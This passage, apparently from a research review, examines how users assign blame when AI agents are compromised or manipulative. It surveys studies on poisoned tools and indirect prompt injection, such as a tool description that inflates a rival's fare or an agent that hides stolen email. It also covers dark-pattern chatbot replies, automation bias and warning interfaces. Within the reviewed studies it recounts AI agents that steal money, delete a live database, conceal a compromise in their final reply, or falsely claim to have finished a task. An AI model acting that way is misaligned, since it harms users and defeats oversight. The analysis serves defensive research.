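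The third row is more relevant to innocent users. In that version, Brown only tells the AI that he hopes to raise money for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, and steals it. Participants blamed Brown about as much as when he had asked the AI to make money. They may have felt that a user shares responsibility for whatever an agent does, but some may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale because they were unsure. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

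People also judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same decision. A human who chose to hack the bank received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. This may not hold in other settings. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, but also a study set in agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company.

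In one study, participants blamed the user less when the AI's developer was also at fault. The developer had either ignored a safety test that revealed the AI's hacking ability or failed to run one. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the theft. They also rated the user, Brown, as a less important cause than other participants had in the versions without a developer, especially when he had only asked for money. Ratings of the AI hardly differed between the versions.

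Another study divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the version where Brown only asked for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. Brown's rating had been 50 when the story described a single AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the tool and the model without blaming Brown less, but they seem to have divided the blame among all three. However, the two ratings of Brown come from groups recruited for different studies, and the later participants were about eight years older on average. Some of the 22-point fall may therefore be due to differences between the groups rather than the change in the story.

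This is the only one of the experiments that separates an agent from a tool. Its tool took the money itself, at the end of the chain, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blamed it most because it was closest to the harm. When a tool is poisoned, though, the user gets the false answer from the agent. If people blame whatever is closest to the harm, they will tend to blame the agent and overlook the tool behind it, but nobody has tested this.

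All the stories also began with an investigation's findings, so participants knew exactly who had done what. Brown was not the victim, and people who have just lost money through their own agent may be more eager to blame someone else, or more embarrassed at having trusted it, than people reading about a stranger.

### When the AI cannot pay

Blaming an AI does not help a victim recover money, because a court cannot order a program to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors, each judging two of four stories in which an AI system had played a part in some harm. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. After being told that an AI is not a legal person, they divided the fault again without it.

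The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether a party was careless, whether the harm would have happened without that party's actions, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm. The resulting percentages therefore combine cause and carelessness, and do not measure moral blame alone.

Thirty-six percent of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so most often in the two stories where the deploying company had contributed to the harm. Jurors assigned the AI some fault in 40% of usable responses when it disclosed an author's unpublished manuscript that an editor had given it, and in 37% when it deleted business data without asking anyone. In the other two stories, the figures were 16% and 10%. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to fault the AI, so thinking of it as a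 person does not seem to explain why jurors blamed it.

Three of the jurors who read the manuscript story started from the same percentages and then did different things with the AI's 15%:

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
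| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A transferred the AI's fault to the company that ran it. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion. Juror C moved fault onto the author and the editor and reduced the company's share.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to someone other than the company. Compared with Juror A's approach, this happened in 71 of the 97 responses that had faulted the AI (73%). Some of the blame went to the user in 48 of them and to the victim in 40. Compared with Juror B's approach, it happened in only 26 of 95 (27%). The higher figure matters more to the people who lose money, but the lower one is a better guide to how often jurors actively turned against the people in the story, because scaling up every share is a natural way to fill a gap.

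In these stories, the user and the victim were different people. Someone whose own agent misleads them is both, so fault assigned to either role would fall on them. If one person had held both roles in Juror C's case, their share of the fault would have risen from 45% to 70%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, they could recover $300 of a $1,000 loss instead of $550. In American states that bar claims from anyone with half or more of the fault, they would recover nothing.

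In another story, scammers use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, and the man they target does not verify the call. On average, jurors gave the victims close to a fifth of the fault, the share the researchers had designed the story to imply. The story stated outright that his failure to verify the call had made the scam succeed, so the result shows that people accept this as a fault when someone points it out, but not that they would think of it themselves.

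Telling jurors about the financial consequences made little difference. Some learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault would decide whether the victim received compensation, or whether the company had to cover the user's share. Their percentages crossed the relevant threshold in 3.9% of cases, compared with 2.3% among jurors who learned rules without such thresholds. Most jurors apparently did not choose their percentages to determine who would pay.

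Nguyen and colleagues propose making negligent companies and users "jointly and severally" liable for harm caused with generative AI. A victim could then collect the whole award from either, which would help when jurors shift the AI's fault to a user with no money. It would not help, as they acknowledge, when jurors shift the fault to the victim, and many misled users are in that position.

Liability does not always depend on fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it applies strict liability to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, so a victim does not have to prove the company was negligent.

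### Recognising a manipulative reply

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the user's point of view by interviewing 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. The interviews covered 11 short conversations based on real incidents, each with two possible replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern. In one conversation, a user asks which colour of light would help them sleep. The neutral reply answers the question, while the other also recommends particular lamps with their prices.

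Participants did not know that one reply in each pair was manipulative, but the interviewer asked whether either of them felt manipulative or deceptive. The published counts for six of the patterns show how much the answers varied:

| What the manipulative reply did | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Turned sexual in a role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Recommended products nobody had asked for | 31 of 34 |
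| Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Gave a needlessly long answer about a simple coding error | 19 of 34 |
| Flattered the user with an inflated estimate of their IQ | 17 of 34 |
| Summarised a paywalled article without disclosing its source | 15 of 34 |

People recognised manipulation most easily when a reply broke an obvious social rule or seemed to be selling something. They also became suspicious of one-sided political claims, invented credentials and references, sudden personal questions, and agreement without reasons. Some noticed the long answer because it wasted their time.

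Participants were more likely to miss manipulation that looked like good manners. In one conversation, a chatbot praises the courage of a user who has stopped taking prescribed medication, and one participant called this "heart-warming". Others took flattery for politeness and a padded answer for thoroughness. Some ignored how a reply was written as long as it contained the information they wanted, and a few felt that something was odd but doubted their own judgment. A compromised agent could benefit from all of these habits, since a good agent would also produce a friendly and thorough report.

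The side-by-side display made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. A reader who sees both answers about bedroom lighting can tell that the product list was unnecessary. The participant who found the praise heart-warming felt deceived only after reading the more responsible reply. Someone using a real agent sees one answer, and nobody asks them whether it is manipulative. Shi and colleagues also don't report how often participants wrongly judged the neutral replies to be manipulative.

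Their overall recognition rate is also uncertain. They report that participants recognised the dark pattern in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%), but also that each person recognised about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The larger figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. For instance, they first report that 17 people recognised the flattery, but later put the number at 25.

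### Reasons for blaming the company, the model or the user

Shi and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible. For the false counsellor, 22 blamed the company or its developers, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. For a reply that invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user.

Those who blamed companies argued that somebody had designed the system to behave this way or had allowed it to, probably for profit. Those who blamed the model cited biased training or said it was in the model's nature to respond this way. Six people blamed users for being taken in by flattery, and one said that users "just blindly trust" the model. Others pointed out that users cannot avoid something they do not know is happening.

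Some participants divided the responsibility or could not assign it. One thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Another suspected a technical fault, and a third felt that something was wrong without knowing whom to blame.

These answers seem to depend on whether the behaviour looked deliberate. A fake professional licence looks like somebody's decision, while invented references look like a malfunction. But the sample replies contained no evidence of either cause, so participants were guessing. A company could have instructed its model to make up references, and a model could have claimed to be a counsellor without being told to. The interviews are useful for the reasons people give, but with 34 young participants, the difference between 13 and 11 means very little.

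Participants who recognised manipulation did not always assign moral blame. In 57 of the 310 cases (18%), they preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A user like this has detected the influence but sees no wrongdoing, so a survey that measured only blame would not record the detection.

### Seeing the trick but not its author

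People can also avoid a manipulative design and still be wrong about where it came from. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) had 29 people carry out tasks on real consumer websites while a browser extension secretly added dark patterns, such as preselected extras and confusing wording. The vast majority of participants did not notice that the researchers had planted these patterns, and presumably thought they were part of the websites.

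They avoided several of the more obvious types of manipulation more than 85% of the time, including fake reviews and messages that tried to make them feel guilty for declining an offer. Their mistake about the source was reasonable, since shopping websites often use such designs and participants had little reason to suspect that researchers had edited the page. But a real attacker could benefit from the same assumption. A traveller who sees an inflated fare for MetroHail may conclude that MetroHail is expensive and blame the company, which the attack has harmed.

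Guo and colleagues' participants used the websites themselves, whereas Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied people who delegate work to agents. They analysed 163,487 Reddit posts, 4,367 of which described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, such as an agent exceeding its authority or falsely claiming to have completed an action. They then asked 73 experienced users how severe and how noticeable each kind of failure was.

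Participants thought that more severe failures were harder to notice. They also rated a failure as more noticeable if they had experienced it than if they only considered it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but a simpler explanation is that people who missed a failure would not know they had experienced it. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest participants reported encountering. It may be rare, or it may often leave nothing for the user to see, as in the MailAgent attack.

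User reports of this kind also tend to describe the agent's behaviour, because that is what the user saw. Someone whose agent falsely claims to have finished a task will probably write that the agent lied, whether the cause was the model, a poisoned tool or the operator. Such complaints can show what goes wrong for users, but not how often an outsider caused it.

### What users would need to know

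To attribute a false answer correctly, a user needs records from inside the agent. TripAgent's answer shows MetroHail's $24 fare as $34 whatever the cause, but the records would differ, and so would the appropriate response:

| Cause of the false fare | Fare the tool returned | What else the records would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date price feed | $34 | An old price | Update or replace the feed |
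| Model error | $24 | No instruction to change the fare | Check the model's figures or change models |
| Poisoned tool | $24 | An instruction in the QuickRide tool's description | Disconnect the tool and warn others |
| Operator's instruction | $24 | An instruction in the system prompt | Change operators and complain |

A user could tell from the raw tool result whether the price feed was bad, but would also need the tool descriptions and the system prompt to tell the other causes apart. Even if neither contained a suspicious instruction, the user would need the agent's full context to conclude that the model had made an error, because an instruction could have come from a web page or message the agent had read earlier.

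Users who blame the wrong thing may leave the problem in place. A user who blames the model may switch to another one and connect the same poisoned tool. In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, the HAT-Lab attacks worked more than 93% of the time across all the models tested, so a new model would probably have repeated the false fare. Users who blame themselves may check the next answer more carefully but never report the tool, and other people will go on using it.

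The agent's reply may give users no reason to suspect an outsider. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked agents in 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed the compromise in its final reply.

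Asking the agent for an explanation is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's live database, then reported that it had done so "without permission". The owner learned from this what had happened, but a model's account of why it did something is also generated text and may be wrong.

Wang and colleagues concluded from 695 reported incidents that how much a user can find out depends on how the operator has set up the agent. The people affected often could not see, stop or undo what an agent was doing. The researchers also lacked information, because incident reports rarely described the approval requirements or the agent's available actions consistently enough to compare cases in detail.

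A user who can switch tools on and off could ask for the same comparison several times with the QuickRide tool connected and several times without it, and check MetroHail's fare in each answer. If the extra $10 appeared only when the tool was connected, the tool would be the most likely cause. The test is not conclusive, because an operator could have told the agent to overstate competitors' fares only when QuickRide was available. To rule that out, the user would have to see the system prompt, which belongs to the operator.

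## Do expertise and familiarity with AI help?

Programmers and doctors seem better placed than most people to catch a compromised agent. A programmer knows that an agent reads tool descriptions its user never sees, and a doctor knows what tends to go with a high depression score. Studies of doctors suggest that knowing a subject helps people resist wrong advice from AI, though even very experienced specialists often accept it. Li and colleagues claim that technical professionals notice less than others, but their data don't establish this.

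### Technical professionals in HAT-Lab

Of HAT-Lab's 303 participants, 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs. When only a disclaimer warned them, these participants noticed something in 6.8% of attempts, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assume that the agent itself is working properly.

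The published percentages and group sizes imply these counts:

| Warning | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder beside each answer | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Pop-up alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |
| All attempts | 44 of 357 (12.3%) | 84 of 552 (15.2%) |

For the disclaimer group, a two-proportion test comparing technical professionals with other participants gives p = .24. If the two were equally good at noticing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. For all attempts together, p = .22. Technical professionals did worse under all three warnings, but that adds little evidence, because three comparisons between equally good groups would also all favor the same group about a quarter of the time.

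If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval across all of them puts technical professionals between 7.4 percentage points worse and 1.6 points better. They are therefore unlikely to have a large advantage, but the data don't show that expertise made anyone worse.

Li and colleagues find the paradox most striking in the two scenarios about code. No technical professional noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of general users. For the skewed code review, the figures were 9.1% and 13.5%. These percentages represent very few people; 8.1% could be three out of 37, and 9.1% could be two out of 22. The researchers also recommended these scenarios to anyone with more than three years of coding experience, so some of the general users who did better may have been capable programmers.

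The study does not really compare experts with novices. Seven of the nine scenarios had nothing to do with code, and programmers have no special knowledge of subjects such as taxi fares. The researchers counted healthcare workers as general users, even if they were checking the medical report. Most of the general users were also well educated and used to AI. Accounts of how scenarios were assigned conflict, so the two groups may also have done different tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their result may not hold for experts in medicine, recruitment or finance.

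### Education, age and experience with AI

Li and colleagues also compared noticing rates by other traits. Their percentages again allow the counts to be worked out:

| Trait | Noticing rate | Noticing rate | Published p | p from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Occasional or less: 12 of 117 (10.3%) | Frequent or daily: 63 of 792 (8.0%) | .209 | .40 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree or less: 58 of 543 (10.68%) | Master's degree or doctorate: 17 of 366 (4.64%) | .003 | .001 |
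| Age | 18 to 34: 60 of 636 (9.4%) | 35 or over: 15 of 273 (5.5%) | .031 | .05 |
| Earlier problems with AI | Yes or unsure: 62 of 651 (9.5%) | No: 13 of 258 (5.0%) | .011 | .03 |
| Confidence in spotting problems | Moderate or less: 20 of 225 (8.9%) | High: 55 of 684 (8.0%) | .916 | .69 |

These figures include only 75 reports of something unusual, while the comparison by occupation includes 128 from the same 909 attempts. One set may leave out people who answered "unsure", but the paper does not explain the difference. The published p-values also don't exactly match those calculated from the counts, though the conclusions are much the same.

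In HAT-Lab, participants who used AI often were no better at noticing attacks than those who used it less. However, only ten participants used it rarely or very rarely, so the study can't show how newcomers would do. Participants who felt sure they could spot an AI's mistakes were as likely to miss the attack as those who did not.

Education has the clearest relationship with noticing. Surprisingly, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less than half as often as everyone else. Li and colleagues regard this as more evidence for the expert's paradox, but those degrees may be in non-technical fields such as history. Although they call their analysis "multi-factor", they tested each trait separately. People with higher degrees tend to be older, and older participants noticed less, so the analysis can't separate the effects of age and education. It also can't rule out that the two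 groups received different scenarios.

The differences for age and earlier problems are less certain. The researchers tested ten factors, and with that many tests, a p-value of .03 or .05 is weak evidence. They suggest that younger people did better because they are more familiar with digital technology, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that frequent AI users had no advantage.

A bad experience with AI could teach people to check its output. Participants who reported a bad experience trusted AI less (3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for other participants) and said they double-checked it more often (4.31 compared with 3.82). But the survey question covered problems they had "heard of or experienced", so a "yes" might mean only that someone had read about them. Causation could also run the other way, since people who notice mistakes easily will remember more of them.

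### Distrust as a cause or a result of noticing

Detection rates differed most by how much people trusted the agent during the task. Participants noticed something in 23.2% of attempts (16 of 69) when they rated their trust in its output at one or two out of five, compared with 7.0% (59 of 840) when they rated it at three or more. The gap was similar between people who found the output inconsistent with their expectations (24.3%) and those who did not (6.9%). Li and colleagues treat these answers as signs of a "security mindset" that helps people resist deception.

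However, they collected both ratings after the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the distrust. A participant who had seen "Universität" in the middle of an English cover letter would naturally rate the letter as less trustworthy and less consistent with expectations. The trust questions came before the question about whether anything seemed unusual, but participants had already seen the letter by then. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring trust before the agent replies. Better still, they could give a random half of the participants a reason to distrust the agent and see whether that half noticed the attack more often.

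Participants rated their trust in AI before the tasks, so noticing an attack can't have affected their ratings, but the results conflict. The 85 people who noticed at least one attack had lower average initial trust than the rest (3.68 compared with 3.96). Yet when the researchers divided all the attempts by initial trust, the noticing rate was 8.21% for people with low trust and 8.33% for people with high trust. The two comparisons must define noticing differently, because 85 people who each noticed an attack could not have produced only 75 reports. Still, if scepticism protected people as much as the authors suggest, it should make some difference in both comparisons.

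The paper also reports that people who said they relied on their "personal judgment" to evaluate the output noticed something in 19.6% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for all participants. The 14.1% includes the people who relied on personal judgment. The rate for everyone else works out at 10.8%, so the gap between the two groups is larger than the published one. But this question also came after the task, and someone who had spotted a mistake would have good reason to say they had used their own judgment.

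### Six patterns of thought

The six patterns of thought that Li and colleagues use to explain missed attacks could affect technical professionals as much as anyone. The table gives the paper's name for each pattern and an invented example.

| Pattern | What a TripAgent user might do |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Wants the cheapest ride before a meeting and looks at nothing else |
| Partial verification | Confirms QuickRide's fare, which is correct, but not MetroHail's |
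| Utility override | Suspects that a fare could be wrong but doesn't want to open two apps |
| Transparency preference | Sees a reminder to check the fares and feels reassured |
| Algorithmic adherence | Sees that the subtraction is right and concludes that the fares are too |
| Vigilance degradation | Stops comparing fares after a month of accurate ones |

The patterns come from participants' comments, not experimental tests. An IT professional with security concerns still thought agents could be "highly effective at reducing manual workload". A teacher used to think AI output needed checking two or three times, but decided that "this was just fine". Comments like these show how people explain their own behaviour, but people often don't know why they overlooked something.

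Li and colleagues do not report how many participants showed each pattern, or whether each was less common among those who noticed an attack. A person who spotted the false fare might also have been concentrating hard and found the agent useful. Some patterns also overlap, so it would be difficult to tell from a short comment whether someone had accepted a risk for convenience or assumed there was none.

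Experiments could test most of these patterns. To test vigilance degradation, researchers could give half of the participants ten accurate fare comparisons before the false one, and give the rest the false one immediately. Møller and colleagues' study of video questions offers some support for this pattern, because people with a reliably correct assistant used it as their only source more often as the study went on. But the participants were also becoming more practised and perhaps more tired, which could also explain the change.

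### Automation bias

Many of the six patterns resemble automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a TripAgent user books QuickRide because of the false fare. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. MailAgent's users risk this second kind, because they see their e-mail answered but no sign of the stolen data.

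*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which attributes such failures to limited attention. People give less of it to a system they expect to work. This would explain why technical knowledge gave HAT-Lab's participants no clear advantage. A programmer may know that a tool description can contain hidden instructions but not think of it while booking a taxi.

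The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The finding about attitudes differs from HAT-Lab's comparison of attempts, in which initial trust made no difference. Some people may have noticed mistakes without correcting them, so the number of corrections is not a direct measure of how many mistakes they noticed.

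To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a method that counts "negative consultations", in which someone abandons a correct initial answer for the system's wrong one. HAT-Lab can't provide this count because participants did not record their own answer before seeing the agent's. *Stuck on Suggestions* also notes that earlier research has not settled whether inexperience makes automation bias worse.

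### Doctors and wrong advice

Experienced radiologists had a clear advantage over less experienced ones in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. Before rating each one, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

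When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well, rating 79.7% and 82.3% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got only 19.8% right, while the very experienced ones got 45.5%. So experience more than doubled the chance of a correct rating in the cases that mattered most, but the most experienced group still got more than half of them wrong. (Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.)

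Experience probably helped because the radiologists could see the mammogram and judge it without consulting another source. When the evidence is available like this, a specialist can verify a claim faster and more reliably than a trainee. TripAgent's users had no such evidence, and technical knowledge could not supply it.

Other medical research mostly supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees accept incorrect AI output more often. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors resisted wrong AI explanations better than laypeople did. However, doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. People who delegate a task to an agent also usually see its answer before forming their own.

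In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors worked with CORA, an agent that searches dermatology textbooks and guidelines, and searches again if it judges that it hasn't found enough. It then answers a question and cites passages. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

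The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how well they could tell good advice from bad, it is more useful to look only at cases in which either the doctor or CORA was initially right, but not both:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Rejected CORA's wrong answer | Rejected CORA's correct answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) | 0.34 |
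| None supports the answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 0.99 |
| All cases | 31 of 48 (65%) | 61 of 171 (36%) | 0.74 |

The last column treats rejecting a wrong answer as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. (It is only a rough guide, because the hits come from questions the doctor had got right and the false alarms from questions the doctor had got wrong.)

Doctors who saw no supporting citation rejected 92% of the wrong answers (middle row), but they also rejected two-thirds of the correct ones, so part of their success came from general suspicion. When a citation seemed to support CORA, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases and were only slightly more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage on the right disease can look like proof without containing the evidence needed to settle the question.

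These were ordinary errors, not manipulation, and only 23 wrong answers had apparent support. The researchers also did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported, so those questions may have been harder. But the result is worrying for anyone who relies on citations to expose false claims, because a planted source, like the comment about the fictitious restaurant near Austin, does support the false answer.

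Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

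The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases would have fallen by about 28 points. This trial is closer to manipulation than the study of CORA because its errors were planted. Every participant had received the 20 hours of training, so measuring how much it helped would require a comparison with untrained doctors, who might have done worse still.

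### Programmers and insecure code

Programmers can also inspect the output, but recent studies of code security have not found that experience clearly helps. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would assess security. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution, whatever their background, and many did not realise their code was insecure.

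Copilot doesn't fully explain the failures, because the developers also failed without it. The test is also a poor measure of differences in skill, because everyone failed it. Still, the result suggests that years of professional work don't guarantee that someone will recognise insecure code.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) looked more directly at familiarity with AI. Its 15 software engineers included some who had trained before AI tools were common, some who had adopted them mid-career and some who had always used them. These differences did not reliably predict how secure their work was when researchers watched them code with an AI assistant, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The engineers now tended to think about security when reviewing finished code rather than while writing it, so they relied mainly on that review to catch security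 errors.

Neither study involved an attacker, and insecure code from an ordinary assistant may be easier or harder to spot than code designed to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which an agent used fake online identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but they were reviewing a stranger's work, which is a normal reason to be suspicious, and were not relying on an assistant of their own.

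## Which interface designs help people notice?

Knowledge of AI gives people little protection, so the interface may have to provide more of it. In HAT-Lab, a pop-up alert raised the noticing rate from 8.6% to 25.0%. In a later chatbot experiment, labels that named each manipulative tactic removed most of the manipulation's effect on people's beliefs. But in both experiments the researchers already knew where the manipulation was. Ordinary software has to find it first, and when manipulation is rare, most of the software's alarms will be false.

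### Three warnings in HAT-Lab

Li and colleagues based their three warnings on familiar designs. The disclaimer appeared once, at the start, like a cookie notice. The reminder was a small icon with a line of text beside every answer, like the padlock in a browser's address bar. The alert was a box that opened when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

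Participants noticed something in 8.6% of attempts with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The gap between the reminder and the alert is nine attempts out of 180, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The disclaimer did clearly worse than either, although the groups differed in size, which makes any comparison between them less reliable. Since most people never noticed the disclaimer, the experiment largely compares people who saw a warning with people who didn't.

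The alert also helped people work out what was wrong. The identification rate was 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert, which fits 31 of 180 attempts. When participants noticed something, they could explain the attack about a third of the time with the disclaimer (15 of 47 attempts) and about two-thirds of the time with the alert (31 of 45). The alert may have given them a particular passage to examine, and its timing or wording may also have hinted at the answer.

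The test conditions favoured the alerts. The researchers planted an attack in every task and describe no software that had to detect it. Participants never saw a false alarm, so they had no reason to learn to ignore alerts. Even so, they reported nothing unusual in 135 of the 180 attempts.

Without clean tasks, it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from general suspicion. Someone who answered "unsure" after an alert may only have been repeating what the alert suggested. The rise in correct explanations is therefore better evidence that the alert helped.

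### The cost of checking

The alert's benefit varied widely between scenarios. Li and colleagues single out these four:

| Agent | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert | What a check would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSearchAgent | 9.8% | 50% | Looking up a citation to see whether it exists |
| CoverLetterAgent | 6.3% | 40% | Rereading the letter |
| TripAgent | 7.9% | 15% | Getting MetroHail's fare from another source |
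| MailAgent | 9.3% | 15% | Finding messages the agent has deleted |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much effort verification takes. Someone who rereads a cover letter after an alert has a good chance of spotting "Universität", and someone who searches for an invented article will not find it. Either check can reveal the problem in a minute.

If an alert makes a TripAgent user reread the fare comparison, they see the same false evidence again. To check it, they need MetroHail's real fare, but the materials that Li and colleagues describe, such as CVs, a mailbox and a code repository, include no second source of fares. These participants may have had no way to check the comparison, and MailAgent's users may have had the same problem.

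A link to the right page may be enough when a check is slow, but the interface has to supply any evidence that is missing from the screen. An alert for TripAgent could show that the tool returned $24 for MetroHail but the answer gave $34. An alert for MailAgent could show the deleted reply and its recipient. Li and colleagues recommend giving users this kind of evidence about where an output came from, but they did not test it as a separate feature.

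The study also did not measure how long any check took, so its explanation based on the effort of checking remains an interpretation. The four scenarios differed in other ways, including subject and how strange the output looked. The alert percentages are also consistent with groups of only 20 people, in which case the figures for web search and travel would represent 10 people and three people. A gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ .04), but it is less surprising because the researchers picked the examples from nine scenarios.

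The video experiment by Møller and colleagues offers modest independent support, because people with the deceiving assistant were more likely to rely on it alone when the videos were longer and checking took more time. A more direct test would give everyone the same false fare and the same alert, but give only half of them a button that displayed the tool's original result.

### Warnings that reassure

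Warnings may have increased misplaced trust among people who still missed the attack. Li and colleagues found that these participants often trusted AI more by the end of the session, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional who missed an attack said the alert had made them more aware of threats, which "improved my overall sense of safety".

Users can reasonably take alerts as a sign that the company behind an agent takes security seriously, just as people feel safer in a building with smoke detectors. But they make a mistake when they treat the existence of an alert as protection and don't check what triggered it.

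Participants also rated how pleasant the experience had been, on a five-point scale:

| Warning | Noticed an attack | Missed the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 3.86 | 4.12 |
| Reminder | 3.87 | 4.30 |
| Alert | 3.96 | 4.59 |

The alert group's high ratings fit false reassurance at least as well as they fit Li and colleagues' explanation, that people welcome an interruption that protects them. The highest rating came from people the alert had failed to protect, and those who noticed an attack gave nearly the same rating whichever warning they saw.

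The effect on trust is less certain than the quotation suggests. People who miss an attack despite an alert may have been more trusting to begin with than people who miss it after an easily overlooked disclaimer, so the warnings may not have caused the whole difference. Participants also estimated how much their own trust had changed by answering a single question at the end, which asked about AI systems in general. Measuring everyone's trust before and after the session, then comparing the whole groups, would avoid both problems.

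Participants mostly wanted more warnings. When asked what agents should do to protect users, 61.1% chose real-time warnings about risky output and 55.8% chose periodic reminders. Only 31.7% chose keeping permissions and data separate between applications. This separation could have stopped SecretaryAgent from copying information about the heart surgery into the flight booking, even if the user noticed nothing.

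### Labels that name the tactic

An alert can show that something is wrong without explaining what. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface, DISARM, that also names the manipulative tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The 488 participants, all in the United States, each chose a topic on which they might ask a chatbot for advice, then exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It gave advice but did not carry out tasks.

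In the control group, 250 people used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, which worked as follows:

1. Before each reply, the model wrote a private plan that selected at most one tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and one hidden incentive.
2. After the third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the labels.
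3. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
4. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and identified the incentive.
5. A summary, which users could open at any time, counted the tactics and incentives in the conversation so far.

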